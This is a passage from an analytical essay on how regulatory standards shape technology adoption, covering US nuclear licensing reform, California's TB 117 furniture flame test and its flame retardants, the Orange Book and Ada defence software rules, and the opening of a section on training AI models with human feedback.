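The extra work costs applicants money. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that promotes new reactor designs, points out that they pay the NRC's fees before they earn any revenue, and that these fees are open-ended. This is hardest on small firms, which are often the ones with unusual designs.

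The NRC's estimates suggest how large the burden was. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, an alternative set of rules for reactors of any type, and called it the first major update to its licensing standards since 1956. Part 53 mostly sets performance standards, so developers who use it no longer need exemptions from requirements written for light-water reactors. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors Proposed Rule* put the net saving for one hypothetical applicant, including the agency's own costs, at $28.1 million to $34.5 million, depending on the discount rate. For the final rule, the NRC expects net savings of $152 million to $203 million, assuming many applicants over 66 years.

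These are modest sums for this industry. Federal loan guarantees for two recent light-water reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were initially $8.3 billion and eventually reached about $12 billion. If the estimates are roughly right, the old rules could put a start-up out of business but cannot explain why large utilities and manufacturers stayed with light water for half a century. Existing factories, fuel suppliers, trained operators and decades of operating data explain more of that, and Part 53 leaves them all in place. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, too recently to show whether other designs will now reach the market.

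A later rule change may affect which designs benefit. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants support a commercial licence with test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). The rule is open to every type of reactor, but a design that the government has chosen to demonstrate will have test data that its competitors lack, so a public grant can also give it an advantage in licensing.

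The other change is that the NRC's independent committee of safety experts will now concentrate on important safety issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but a developer with an unfamiliar reactor can therefore expect closer review than one with another light-water plant, even under rules that no longer favour a design by name.

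## California's furniture fire test and flame retardants

California set its furniture fire test first and manufacturers then settled on the cheapest way to pass it, whereas American nuclear licensing rules took shape around a reactor that utilities had already chosen. From 1975, the foam inside upholstered furniture had to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers added flame-retardant chemicals to the foam and kept doing so for almost forty years, although government scientists had found by 1985 that the treated foam burned much like ordinary foam.

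### The test and the cheapest way to pass it

The rule was originally a response to fires started by cigarettes. Callahan, Roe and Hawthorne (2012) report in a Chicago Tribune investigation that lawmakers had tried since the 1920s to require cigarettes less likely to start fires. Those attempts failed and people kept dying, so California's regulators decided to fireproof the furniture instead. A 1972 law required the state's furniture bureau to define "fire retardant", and the bureau published its definition in 1975 as Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117).

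TB 117 required manufacturers to test a sofa's materials separately. It included a cigarette test for the fillings and a weak requirement for the cover fabric. But its main emphasis was on the test that held an open flame to the filling, according to the California Bureau of Electronic and Appliance Repair, Home Furnishings and Thermal Insulation's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2013).

A manufacturer can slow a furniture fire by changing the cover, putting a fire-resistant barrier under the cover, or changing the foam. TB 117's flame test used bare foam, so only changing the foam helped a manufacturer pass, however good the barrier was. *Oversight Hearing on State Furniture Flammability Standards* (Wieckowski, 2012), a memo to a state assembly committee, describes chemical additives as the most economical and convenient way to make foam pass the test.

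The bureau maintained throughout that TB 117 was a performance rule because it did not prescribe any material or manufacturing method. This was formally true, but in practice the choice of what to expose to the flame determined which material or method manufacturers used. The effect was much like that of a handicap in Arthur's model large enough to give one technology the whole market from the first sale.

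The test also determined how much retardant manufacturers used. Retardants cost much more than the foam they protect, so manufacturers are unlikely to use more than they need to pass, as *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture* (2023) points out about British furniture. In California, the foam had to resist a candle-sized flame for 12 seconds. Any test that sets a fixed pass mark on a proxy for the real hazard gives firms a similar reason to do only the minimum, including China's safety tests for generative AI, which set required pass rates.

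No other state had a mandatory flammability standard for household furniture, but most national manufacturers came to follow California's across North America, which spared them from making separate products for one large state. The flame retardant they mainly used was pentaBDE, which is bromine-based. The California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *Bill Analysis* (2011) reports that North America accounted for 98% of the world's pentaBDE use in 1999, and that TB 117 was probably the main reason. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* estimates that the United States and Canada used about 46,000 tonnes of it between 1970 and 2004, mostly in furniture.

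### How finished furniture burned

On a real sofa the cover catches fire first, and by the time the fire reaches the foam, the flame is much larger than the one in the test. In November 1985, fire scientists Vytenis Babrauskas and John Krasny of the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, reported no significant difference between untreated foam and foam made to pass TB 117. In 1997, staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) concluded that cover fabrics affect a fire more than fillings do.

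The CPSC later burned whole chairs. *Upholstered Furniture Full Scale Chair Tests* (Mehta, 2012) describes 64 of them, built in 16 combinations from four cotton fabrics, treated or untreated foam, and either a barrier or ordinary padding. Technicians held a butane flame in the crevice between seat and back for 70 seconds and measured the heat the chair gave off. With a barrier, the fire took 3.3 times as long to reach its first peak, and the peak was lower. The peaks for treated and untreated foam differed by about 7%, which Mehta judged practically insignificant.

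The flame in these trials was stronger than a match or a candle, so treated foam might still sometimes stop a very small fire from taking hold. All the covers were cotton, and the barrier made little difference to the peak under heavy denim. Still, the result agrees with the 1985 finding, and neither laboratory sold retardants or barriers.

TB 117 also concentrated on open flames, which cause fewer furniture-fire deaths than smoking materials. The bureau put California's deaths from upholstered-furniture fires at about 50 a year, 44 of them related to smoking. Lock, who led the CPSC's furniture project, attributes 48% of such deaths nationwide between 2014 and 2016 to smoking materials and 9% to small open flames. Cigarettes make furniture smoulder, and CPSC research from 2005 found that a smouldering cigarette did more damage to a cover over foam with a low dose of retardant than to one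 over untreated foam.

Barriers therefore protected better against fire, at least for most of the fabrics in the chair trials. Their cost is less certain. The American Home Furnishings Alliance, the manufacturers' trade body, said a barrier requirement would roughly double product and labour prices, because workers would have to cover each sofa twice. The bureau replied, in effect, that many affordable barriers could replace the padding manufacturers already wrapped around the foam. Neither claim came from a disinterested party with a published costing.

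By comparison, a federal mattress rule that took effect in 2007 requires a test of the complete product. Gas burners imitate burning bedding, and the mattress's peak heat release must not exceed 200 kilowatts. According to *New Thinking on Flame Retardants* (2008), one way manufacturers met the rule was by using barriers, some of them made from fibres that do not burn. A barrier could help a mattress pass because the laboratory burned the whole product. Even so, when the Tribune had 27 baby mattresses tested in 2012, 11 contained significant amounts of a retardant that manufacturers had withdrawn from children's pyjamas in the 1970s over cancer concerns.

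A law requiring self-extinguishing cigarettes, which lawmakers had previously failed to pass, may have been the most effective remedy. California's took effect in January 2007, and by 2011 all 50 states had one. An analyst at the National Fire Protection Association projected that deaths in fires started by smoking materials would fall to between 23% and 44% of their level in 2003, the last year before any state had such a law. Smoking was also declining, so the new cigarettes would not account for the whole drop.

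### Exposure and harm

PentaBDE does not bond to foam, so it slowly escapes and settles in house dust. Small children swallow the dust because they play on the floor and put their hands in their mouths. *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* (2011) measured the chemicals in the blood of 264 seven-year-olds born and raised in California and 283 five-year-olds in the parts of Mexico that most of the Californian children's mothers came from. The Californian children had seven times as much in their blood on average as the Mexican children, and three times as much as their own mothers had during pregnancy.

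The two groups of children lived in different countries and differed in age and in many other ways besides their sofas. But house dust samples point to the same cause, since levels of the pentaBDE chemicals were 7 to 10 times higher in California than in other parts of the United States and Canada.

The evidence that these amounts did harm is weaker than the evidence of exposure. Animal experiments linked the chemicals to problems with learning, memory and hormones. Researchers at Berkeley found that Californian women with more retardant in their blood had lower fertility, but other causes could explain the association. Governments acted before harm was proven. California passed a ban on pentaBDE in 2003, the European Union also banned it, and the only American manufacturer stopped making it in 2004.

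None of these bans changed the flame test, so furniture makers still needed a flame retardant for their foam. Many used Firemaster 550, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had welcomed as an improvement. Others used chlorinated tris, the chemical from the pyjamas. A study of American couches found Firemaster 550 in 13 of them, most sold within the previous seven years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toxic flame retardants common in household couches* (2012). Firemaster 550's manufacturer had found low birth weight and malformed bones in rats at high doses, but said there was no harm at the levels it expected in the environment. CPSC researchers had warned in 2006 that chlorinated tris in furniture would expose children to nearly twice the daily dose the agency considered acceptable.

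Banning flame retardants one at a time could not end the practice of treating furniture filling with them, because the test still required treated filling. The replacement was usually less well studied than the chemical it replaced.

### The case for retardants

Flame retardants work in large enough quantities. In 1987 the chemical industry commissioned Babrauskas's team to burn chairs, televisions and cables containing potent retardants that the industry had chosen. A room full of treated products gave people 15 times as long to escape as one full of untreated products. Manufacturers cited the figure for years. Babrauskas objected that his samples held far more retardant than anyone puts in household goods, and that he had reported that furniture with the usual amounts burned no more slowly than untreated furniture. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, answered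 that it had only said retardants "can provide" such an increase.

The council's other main evidence was a series of industry-funded studies of televisions. The studies estimated the rate of television fires across Europe from a Swedish count of 32 electrical fires in western Stockholm, eight of which had started in televisions. The lead researcher, Margaret Simonson, defended the extrapolation by saying that solid data were scarce and that a British study had found similar rates elsewhere. Even if the estimate was right, it concerned plastic casings and offered little evidence about foam underneath fabric.

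The case for flame retardants is stronger under British rules. Since 1988, these have required both covers and fillings to resist small flames, and manufacturers mostly comply by adding chemicals to both. *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure* accepts that this makes upholstery harder to ignite, but also notes that British house dust contains some of the world's highest concentrations of retardants. Using enough retardant in both covers and fillings apparently provides some protection, whereas Californians got little protection despite much of the same exposure.

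Opponents of reform also made the fair point that a test limited to cigarettes would miss other fire hazards. Citizens for Fire Safety, a group that campaigned to keep TB 117, said open flames were the second leading cause of fatal fires. A Teamsters union branch mentioned candles, electrical faults and children playing with fire. The Vinyl Institute's *How is California Lowering Furniture Fire Safety?* (2014) objected to the loss of the flame test in similar terms. These hazards are real, but the objection holds only if foam made to pass TB 117 protected people from them, and the burned chairs showed little sign that it did.

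### Who defended the test

Tobacco companies were the first large industry to promote flame-retardant furniture, because it offered an alternative to laws that would force them to change their cigarettes. Callahan and colleagues found the details in documents the companies released after lawsuits. Peter Sparber, a former vice president of the Tobacco Institute, helped organise the National Association of State Fire Marshals in 1989. He appeared to advise it as a volunteer, but the institute was paying him. In 1992 the marshals petitioned for federal rules on flame-retardant furniture. One of the association's founders says the marshals made their own decisions but regrets taking tobacco money.

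States then began to pass fire-safety laws for cigarettes, and the tobacco companies no longer had a reason to care about furniture standards. By then Sparber was working for the manufacturers of flame retardants, who had a more direct interest in those standards. As long as California tested bare foam, furniture makers had to buy flame retardants to add to it.

Citizens for Fire Safety described itself as a coalition of fire professionals, doctors and community activists, but its filings listed three members: Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, the world's largest retardant manufacturers. It received about $17 million between 2008 and 2010 and spent most of it on lobbying and politics. Its best-known witness, the burn surgeon David Heimbach, told Californian legislators in 2011 about a baby who had died after a candle set fire to a pillow without retardants. The Tribune found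 no record of such a baby. Heimbach first said that the story was an anecdote and that he had not been under oath. He later said through a lawyer that he had changed details to protect a patient's privacy. Chemtura and Albemarle maintained that their products were safe and effective.

By 2011, the furniture makers' trade alliance and the Polyurethane Foam Association both supported a bill to change the TB 117 test. Furniture makers had to obey TB 117, which added to their costs and benefited their suppliers. Regulated firms can gain from a rule they already meet if it burdens newcomers, but every furniture maker could buy the same treated foam, so TB 117 gave none of them an advantage over the others.

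### How California changed the test

Mark Leno, a San Francisco legislator, introduced four bills on flame retardants in four years, and all of them failed.

| Bill | What it would have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AB 706 (2008) | Restricted the chemicals in bedding products, using a state comparison of alternatives | Failed on the Senate floor |
| SB 772 (2009) | Exempted baby products from the flammability rules | Died in an Assembly committee |
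| SB 1291 (2010) | Put flame retardants into the state's review of hazardous chemicals | Lapsed without a final vote |
| SB 147 (2011) | Let manufacturers pass a smoulder test instead, without using chemicals | Failed in committee |

SB 147's defeat is the clearest measure of the resistance, because the bill would have let any firm keep using the old flame test. The committee's analysis lists 36 organisations and firms in favour, including the state's main firefighters' union, and six against. The bill lost by eight votes to one on 25 April 2011 and by the same margin a week later, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2011). Lobbying is the obvious explanation. The San Francisco Bay Guardian reported that supporters of AB 706 had put the bromine companies' spending against that bill at $6 million to $9 million. However, some opponents of SB 147, such as a firefighters'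 union in Orange County, argued that a state with so many fires should not relax its standards.

None of this legislation was strictly necessary, because the 1972 law had left the definition of "fire retardant" to the bureau, which could rewrite the test by regulation. Yet the March 2000 edition of TB 117 still contained the open-flame test, fifteen years after the National Bureau of Standards report. The bureau did make a smaller change by regulation in December 2010, when it adopted most of the failed SB 772 as a rule.

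The Tribune published its investigation in May 2012. On 18 June, Governor Jerry Brown asked the bureau to revise the standard and reduce the use of toxic retardants. The new version, TB 117-2013, took effect in January 2014, about 18 months after the governor's request and about 28 years after the 1985 report.

The new test replaces the open flame with a lit cigarette. A technician puts the cigarette in the crevice of a small mock-up made from the cover fabric and standard foam, and measures how far the char spreads. A fabric that fails can still go on a sofa if the manufacturer puts a barrier under it that passes a separate test.

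Switching to the new test cost manufacturers very little. The bureau based it on a voluntary industry standard that had existed since the late 1990s and that 80% to 85% of American manufacturers already met. A firm that wanted to run the test itself might need an enclosure costing about $200, but it would save on gas for the flame. Manufacturers told the bureau they could easily absorb the expense if they had time to use up old stock.

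These low costs suggest that retardants had not become entrenched in the way Arthur describes. Manufacturers used treated foam to comply with the rule, not because decades of use had made it too good or too closely tied to other equipment to give up. The rule itself was hard to change because the bureau responsible for it had little reason to reopen it and three chemical companies had a strong interest in keeping it. Officials deserve part of the blame for the delay under Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, because the better option was known and affordable well before 2012.

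### A national standard and its results

In *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB 117-2013* (2016), CPSC staff advised against making the replacement standard a national rule and said they expected no significant improvement in fire safety from it. They knew of no study showing that a fabric's result on the small mock-up predicts how a full-size sofa will burn. They also found that the standard foam and fabric vary from batch to batch, and that measuring char length can miss smouldering that travels down into the crevice.

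Congress nevertheless made TB 117-2013 a federal standard from June 2021, through the COVID-19 Regulatory Relief and Work From Home Safety Act, passed in December 2020. It was reasonable to prefer it to the old test, because it addresses the main cause of fatal furniture fires and manufacturers can pass it without flame-retardant chemicals. But replacing it with a better test would now take federal action.

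It is hard to say how much the new test alone reduced retardant use. In 2016, CPSC staff thought they had too little information to predict what manufacturers would do. California had also required labels stating whether furniture contained retardants. The furniture trade dropped its opposition to the labeling law once Leno agreed to clarify the definition, according to Capital & Main's *California Expose*. Since 2020, the state has banned the sale of new upholstered furniture containing most of these chemicals. The Green Science Policy Institute's *Flame Retardants in Furniture* credits the revised standards with preventing the use of tens of millions of pounds of retardants, but the institute led the campaign for those standards.

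Britain, which kept its flame tests, offers a rough comparison. As of 2023, most British manufacturers still used retardants because of those tests, while American and European rules no longer gave manufacturers a reason to put retardants in fillings.

Deaths in American fires that began on upholstered furniture averaged 390 a year in 2011 to 2013 and 470 in 2014 to 2016, but the increase is weak evidence for the chemical companies' warnings. The number of fires fell slightly, from 4,700 a year to 4,400. Small open flames accounted for only about 40 of the later deaths a year, so even if the new test had caused all of them, it would explain just half of the increase. Most of the sofas in American homes also still predated the new test.

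Those older sofas still release flame retardants. Heather Stapleton, a chemist at Duke University, tested the cushions of one couch more than two decades old and found that pentaBDE still made up about 4% of the foam's weight.

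## The Orange Book and Ada: two US defence rules for trustworthy software

California's furniture test spread across North America because manufacturers found it cheaper to make one product than two. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense adopted two software rules that it hoped would spread in a similar way. The Orange Book graded the security of computer systems and required mathematical proof for the highest grade. The other rule required defence software to be written in Ada, a programming language designed for reliability. Computer companies met the Orange Book's easier grades but mostly ignored the harder ones, and few firms used Ada for civilian customers. By the end of the 1990s the department had dropped the Ada requirement, and an international scheme had replaced the Orange Book.

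### Keeping secrets on a shared computer

In the 1960s, computers began to serve many users at once, so secret and unclassified work could sit in the same memory. The US Air Force's airlift command, for example, wanted to plan occasional secret missions on a computer that people without security clearance also used. An expert panel advised in 1970 that no existing technology made this safe. In 1972, a second panel reported that every test team trying to break into an existing system had succeeded. It estimated that the lack of secure shared systems cost $100 million a year.

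David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research contractor Mitre, then wrote the definition of security that the Orange Book later adopted. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) explains its two main rules. A program may not read a file classified above the clearance of the person using it. A program that can read secret files may not write to a file with a lower classification. The second rule guards against a program that does its job but quietly copies secrets to where an enemy can read them. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts secure and obeys the rules at every step.

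Real computers did not fit the rules neatly. The program that manages a printer queue has to handle both top-secret and unclassified documents, so designers had to exempt it from the second rule and trust it. Programs can also leak information without writing anything. If a computer blocks changes to a file while it is being read, a program with access to secrets can open and close an unclassified file in a pattern, and a second program can decode the pattern by noting when its own attempts to change the file fail. Developers in the 1970s could not close every such channel, and closing them often slowed the machine badly.

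### The classes and the proof at the top

The department published the Orange Book in August 1983 and issued the definitive version in December 1985. Its formal title is *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, and the nickname comes from its cover. The National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, evaluated products and assigned each to a class. The last column below totals the yearly evaluation counts for 1984 to 1998 from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). Some products were evaluated several times because their makers submitted successive versions.

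| Class | What the system had to do | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: it had failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Keep users' data separate | 1 |
| C2 | Make each user log in and keep a record of security events | 32 |
| B1 | Label data by classification and enforce the secrecy rules | 28 |
| B2 | Follow a formal security model and deal with hidden channels | 6 |
| B3 | Check all access through a small, tamper-proof core | 5 |
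| A1 | Do the same as B3, with a formal proof of the design | 4 |

The center's staff expected companies to enter at C2, add the secrecy rules to reach B1 and climb from there.

For A1, developers wrote an exact description of the system's design in a formal language, then used an approved theorem-proving program to show that the design obeyed the security model. They did not have to prove that the finished code followed the design. The drafts had included a further class, A2, that would have required this, but proving code was too slow. One early project suggested that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, had a 10,000-line core, which would have taken one specialist between 7 and 20 years to verify at that rate.

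Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, called this arrangement a "travesty of mathematical proof", because computers run code, not designs. Peter Neumann, a security researcher at SRI International, defended it, arguing that a proof about code is irrelevant if the design is wrong and that companies change their products too fast for anyone to prove everything. Design proofs were probably the better use of scarce specialists, but an A1 rating still provided less assurance than the word "proof" suggests. In one early effort at the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, the mathematicians fell behind the programmers and derived the formal description from the code.

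### Why so few systems reached the top

Only four of the 76 evaluations ended in an A1 rating. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, entered development in 1984 and reached A1 in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a major computer maker, conceived an A1 system in 1981 and began full outside trials in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was ageing, the system could not connect to Ethernet, and many customers had moved from shared machines to individual workstations. DEC cancelled the product in 1990 because it expected too few sales.

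Lipner was the DEC manager who made that decision, so he knows the case firsthand but also has a reason to judge the market harshly. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers, but Honeywell's experience supports his view. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company settled for B3.

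MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Evaluation took so long that a highly secure product was expensive and outdated by the time it went on sale. Government buyers then weakened their own security requirements and chose something newer. That kept the market small, which kept the price high. Export controls on the highest classes also made foreign sales harder.

The lower classes had similar but milder problems. A 1982 draft of the Orange Book named IBM's security product RACF as a likely C2 system, but in 1984 the evaluators put it in C1. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents at C2 and B1, though the text required very little, and companies hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use. According to *Computers at Risk* (1991), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, companies got no credit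 for security features beyond those on the list. A company with a better idea was in the same position as a furniture maker who fitted a fire barrier under California's old test.

By the late 1980s the center had lowered its goal. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluators finished 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 from 1991 to 1998, with a peak of 17 in 1994. The policy worked because most companies submitted their standard operating systems, so an agency could hardly buy one that had not been through a C2 evaluation. But C2 required features such as logins and audit records, which ordinary customers could also use, and Lipner considers it an open question whether companies would have added them anyway.

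Private customers did not want what the higher classes offered. Banks cared more about stopping people from altering records than from reading them, and they had no security clearances for the software to enforce. Even for military messages, a system built on Bell and LaPadula's rules proved almost unusable in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment. The Orange Book failed both because proof was slow and because it established a property that few buyers wanted, so a faster prover would have solved only part of the problem.

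### What survived in the Common Criteria

Several American allies wrote their own versions of the Orange Book, so a company might need two evaluations to sell on both sides of the Atlantic. The governments eventually agreed on a single scheme, the Common Criteria, which by Lipner's account they signed in 1999. The Orange Book had tied security functions to assurance, the strength of the evidence that those functions work, so only an elaborate system could earn the highest rating. The Common Criteria mostly follow the European idea of separating the two, which lets a company seek strong evidence for a simple device. One of the people behind the Orange Book objected that buyers would pick and choose and get hurt.

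At first, evaluators worked much as before, relying on extensive design documents and frequent rulings on what the text meant. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. The member countries eventually replaced the detailed examinations with tests of narrowly specified features. In 2014, the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, once the main use of the Orange Book, did not provide enough security to justify their cost.

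Governments kept evaluating commercial products. By 2015, 17 countries were running evaluations under the Common Criteria and nine more accepted the results. But the secrecy rules survived only in a few specialised products, including a descendant of SCOMP. Evaluators also kept demanding design documents for some twenty years before member countries began to question the process in about 2005. This is the closest the Orange Book came to lock-in, and it happened among public bodies, which did not lose sales when a procedure stopped being useful.

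### Ada and the evidence for it

Ada began as an attempt to escape a different kind of lock-in. In the 1970s the Department of Defense had software in an estimated 450 languages and dialects, and often only a system's original developer could maintain it. Its computing costs rose by 51% between 1968 and 1973, although hardware was becoming much cheaper. The department decided that no existing language suited the computers built into weapons, and it brought in experts from many countries to help design a new one. Ada came out in 1980 and became a standard in 1983.

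Ada catches many mistakes before or while a program runs. A programmer can declare that speeds and distances are different kinds of number, and the compiler, which turns the program's text into working software, then rejects any code that adds one to the other. If a running program tries to read the eleventh item in a list of ten, Ada stops with an error that the programmer can plan for. A program in C, Ada's main commercial rival, may carry on and use whatever is in that part of memory.

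In 1983 the US Department of Defense required Ada for new mission-critical systems, and in 1987 it extended the rule to most of its software. A project could use another approved language if a senior official granted a waiver. In the mid-1990s the department asked the National Research Council to review the policy. The council's report, *Ada and Beyond* (1997), collected the available comparisons of defects per 1,000 lines of code.

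| Type of software | Ada | C | C++ | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | 0.10 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Flight dynamics (NASA) | 2.10 | – | – | 4.80 |
| Weapon systems | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | – |
| Military information systems | 3.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | – |

The figures for compilers and tools come from Zeigler (1995), the most careful of these studies. It covered more than a million lines in each language, all from one large project with stable, experienced teams. Ada needed about 16% more lines for the same feature. After adjusting for that, Zeigler found C had 5.9 times as many defects per feature and cost 1.37 times as much. Differences in staff, difficulty or experience did not seem to explain the gap.

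The other evidence on cost is mixed. Ada cost less per line than C in weapon systems ($150 versus $175) but was more expensive in information systems ($30 versus $25). NASA's Ada teams saved money at first by reusing code, but its Fortran teams copied the technique and made similar gains. Fortran's defect rate still stayed more than twice as high as Ada's. Boeing wrote 70% of the new code for its 777 airliner in Ada and found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems in it.

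The National Research Council committee concluded that Ada led to fewer defects and greater reliability, but that the evidence for lower costs was weaker. It complained that most of the data were proprietary, incomplete or impossible to compare. Two of the firms represented on the committee sold Ada products, but its conclusion is cautious and fits the figures. Ada was probably the better choice for weapons software.

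### How the Ada requirement ended

By 1994 about a third of the department's mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages was in Ada. Another 22% was in C, which had never been on the list of approved languages. Ada was little used outside defence. One estimate put it at 2% of all computer applications in the United States. In 1996 job advertisements from two newspapers, Ada made up less than 3% of the references to programming languages and tools, while C and C++ were each above 23%.

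Problems with the first Ada compilers help to explain this. Good compilers took several years to appear after 1980, and the early ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. Export controls and a focus on defence contractors made them hard for anyone else to get. Many organisations tried Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in other languages. The National Research Council committee found that most were unwilling to reconsider Ada, even though the tools had improved greatly and a revised version of the language, Ada 95, had been released. These organisations behaved like the buyer in Cowan's model who drops a good method after an early failure and never learns of the mistake. The department's rule could force its contractors to keep trying Ada, but it did not apply to other private firms.

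The Ada rule also had little effect on some contractors. The committee learned of only 31 waivers since 1992, far too few to account for all the defence code in other languages, so most projects that avoided Ada had evidently never asked for one. No Pentagon official had cracked down on them, according to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996). Officials granted most of the requests they received. But some managers feared that asking would reflect badly on them and used Ada where it was not worthwhile, so the rule constrained cautious managers more than the people with the best reason for an exemption.

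The committee recommended keeping the requirement for weapons and other combat software, where few commercial products existed, and dropping it for everything else. It also told the department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools and training or abandon the rule. The department was then planning to cut such spending from $10 million a year to almost nothing. Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, went further than the committee advised. His memorandum of 29 April 1997, *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997), ended the requirement for all software, including weapons. Projects still had to consider Ada, but they no longer needed a waiver to choose another language.

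The department could not abandon Ada so easily, because it had about 50 million lines of combat software in the language and no quick or cheap way to translate them. This was a large switching cost, but it does not show harmful lock-in, because the committee thought Ada was the best language for that work.

### How large a buyer has to be

Both rules covered only one buyer's purchases, so their effect on other buyers depended on that buyer's share of the market. Arthur's model shows how much that share matters. Suppose the learning rate is still 0.2 points per adoption, the government always buys A, and every private buyer naturally prefers B by 2 points. Each new buyer is the government with probability *g*. Private buyers switch to A only if it gets ten adoptions ahead of B.

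Let *r* be the chance that A's lead ever rises by one from its present level. With probability *g* the next buyer is the government, and the lead rises by one. Otherwise it falls by one and must rise by two, which happens with probability *r*². So *r* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*², and when *g* is below one half the solution is *r* = *g*/(1 − *g*). A lead of ten takes ten such steps, so A's chance of winning over private buyers is (*g*/(1 − *g*))¹⁰.

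If the government makes up 45% of buyers, that chance is about 13%. At 40% it is under 2%, and at 10% it is less than one in three billion. A government with at least half the market is certain to succeed eventually. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but in any version of the model a small buyer has very little influence over a market that prefers something else.

Even a small government purchase can shape the market if it comes early enough. If the government buys ten units of A before any private buyer arrives, private buyers choose A from the start, however small the government's share later becomes. The US Navy's reactor purchases came close to this pattern, because they preceded most orders for power stations. The software rules came too late to have this effect. The American military had been the world's most important computer customer since the 1940s, but by the 1980s and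 1990s private demand was growing much faster. The effect of the terms that US agencies now write into contracts for AI models also depends on how early they come relative to private demand.

The model also suggests that such a mandate becomes harder to keep as B gets further ahead, because the government gives up more each time it buys A. With Ada, it gave up access to some software, because makers of commercial packages provided interfaces for C programs first, and the Ada versions often came months or years later and cost more.

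Both rules also imposed delays that California's furniture test did not. A furniture maker could comply by ordering treated foam, whereas an A1 developer faced years of evaluation and early Ada users had to wait for usable compilers. These delays mattered more because computing changed quickly, from shared mainframes to workstations and then to networks. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) warn in *Repurposing the Wheel* that, for much the same reason, standards tied to one AI architecture may not stay useful for long.

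Easy exemptions weakened both rules further. They reduced the risk of entrenching a poor method and spared agencies some bad purchases. But companies could not count on the demand the rules were supposed to create, so firms that had invested in A1 products lost money. Suppliers hesitate to invest unless a government keeps buying, and committing to keep buying makes the government less flexible.

### Did the rules give formal methods a bad name?

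A mandate can do harm without locking anything in, for example by putting people off a promising technique. Formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include design and code proofs, acquired a poor reputation. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* quotes a US standards agency describing them as "taking far too long" and needing a doctorate to use. Ada required no proofs, so the Orange Book is the more likely cause.

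Stephen Walker, the official who had launched the evaluation programme in 1978, later blamed its administrators for some of the damage. Once they approved a theorem prover for A1 work, its developers had to adapt it to Multics, an ageing shared system that the evaluators used, just as other researchers were moving to individual machines. The approved tools also became subject to export controls. Walker complained that this consumed everyone's energy without advancing the technology. Lipner adds that the Orange Book drew security researchers into "blind alleys", including formal models of secrecy that customers did not want.

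But formal methods were already in difficulty before 1983. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had verified only 35% to 40% of a small operating-system core when their project ended. In 1982 the Defense Department cancelled Autodin II, a secure network whose contract called for formal verification, after it had fallen two and a half years behind schedule. Defence and security agencies also funded much of the early work on theorem provers, so without their money the field might have had fewer tools as well as fewer failures. The Orange Book probably worsened the reputation of formal methods, but they were so slow in those years that they would have gained a similar reputation anyway.

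Ada suffered more clearly from being associated with compulsion. The committee thought that Ada's military publicity had put off many academics, and only 6 of the 53 leading American computer science programmes taught the language in 1996. Jerry Rudisin, a vice president of the Ada supplier Rational Software, told the trade journalist Keller that ending the requirement could help Ada by making engineers less hostile to it. Rudisin had an interest in sounding positive about losing a guaranteed market, but he was also well placed to hear what customers disliked.

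Formal methods have since recovered. CSIAC, a defence information centre, reports that a later programme by DARPA, the department's research agency, showed that formal methods could effectively secure military systems. Some commercial software companies have also adopted formal verification, according to the National Academies' *Assurance*.

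## Training on human feedback: standard practice without a public mandate

Training on human feedback spread through the AI industry although no government required it, whereas the US Department of Defense could not get civilian buyers to adopt Ada or the Orange Book's higher classes. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), the method began as safety research and by 2025 was a default step for many developers. If safety methods become more attractive with use, as Arthur's model assumes, the effect should be visible in this case, where no public mandate could also explain the adoption.

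### How the method works

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers correct this with further training, which has three steps when it uses human feedback.

1. People see two or more answers to the same request and mark which they prefer.
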